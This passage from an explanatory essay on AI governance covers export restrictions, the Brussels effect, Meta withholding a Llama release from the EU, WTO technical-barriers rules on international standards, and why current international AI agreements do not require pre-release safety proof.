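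An export restriction can protect people in countries that have no AI regulator, but the exporting country can also lift it without their consent. European customers got Anthropic's models back when the American government was satisfied, whether or not their own governments were. An American order also does not bind developers in China, some of whom publish their models' weights.

### National rules and shared ones

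A large importing market's rules can influence developers abroad. If a company has to run a test to sell to 450 million Europeans, it may be cheapest to run the same test on every model it sells. Other governments may also copy the rules. Scholars call both the Brussels effect. Canada and Brazil drafted AI bills similar to the EU's law, but Canada's lapsed in January 2025.

Companies can also keep their products out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new version of its Llama model, citing unpredictable regulation. Europeans lost the product, but Meta could still develop it. A national ban on sales wouldn't stop development abroad either, and a model trained there could attack European computers without ever being on sale in Europe.

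A joint rule would narrow that gap if it included the countries where developers train their models. It would also be easier to defend. Under the TBT Agreement, a panel presumes that a safety requirement based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although the complaining country can rebut this. The agreement also encourages governments to accept one another's test results, which would save developers from repeating tests in every market. American importers would also pay more if tariffs applied to twenty countries instead of one.

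The drawback of a joint standard is that every participant has to agree to it. The EU's 15 governments could not reach a majority on GM crops even though they shared a law, a court and scientific advisers. Countries competing to lead in AI have less in common, so their standard may be weak or arrive late.

Current agreements are far from such a rule. *From transparency to standards* (Azevedo, 2025) describes a WTO committee on technical barriers to trade where governments discuss each other's planned AI regulations before they take effect. The committee cannot approve or enforce those regulations. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promised in a digital trade deal to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies. None of these agreements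 requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
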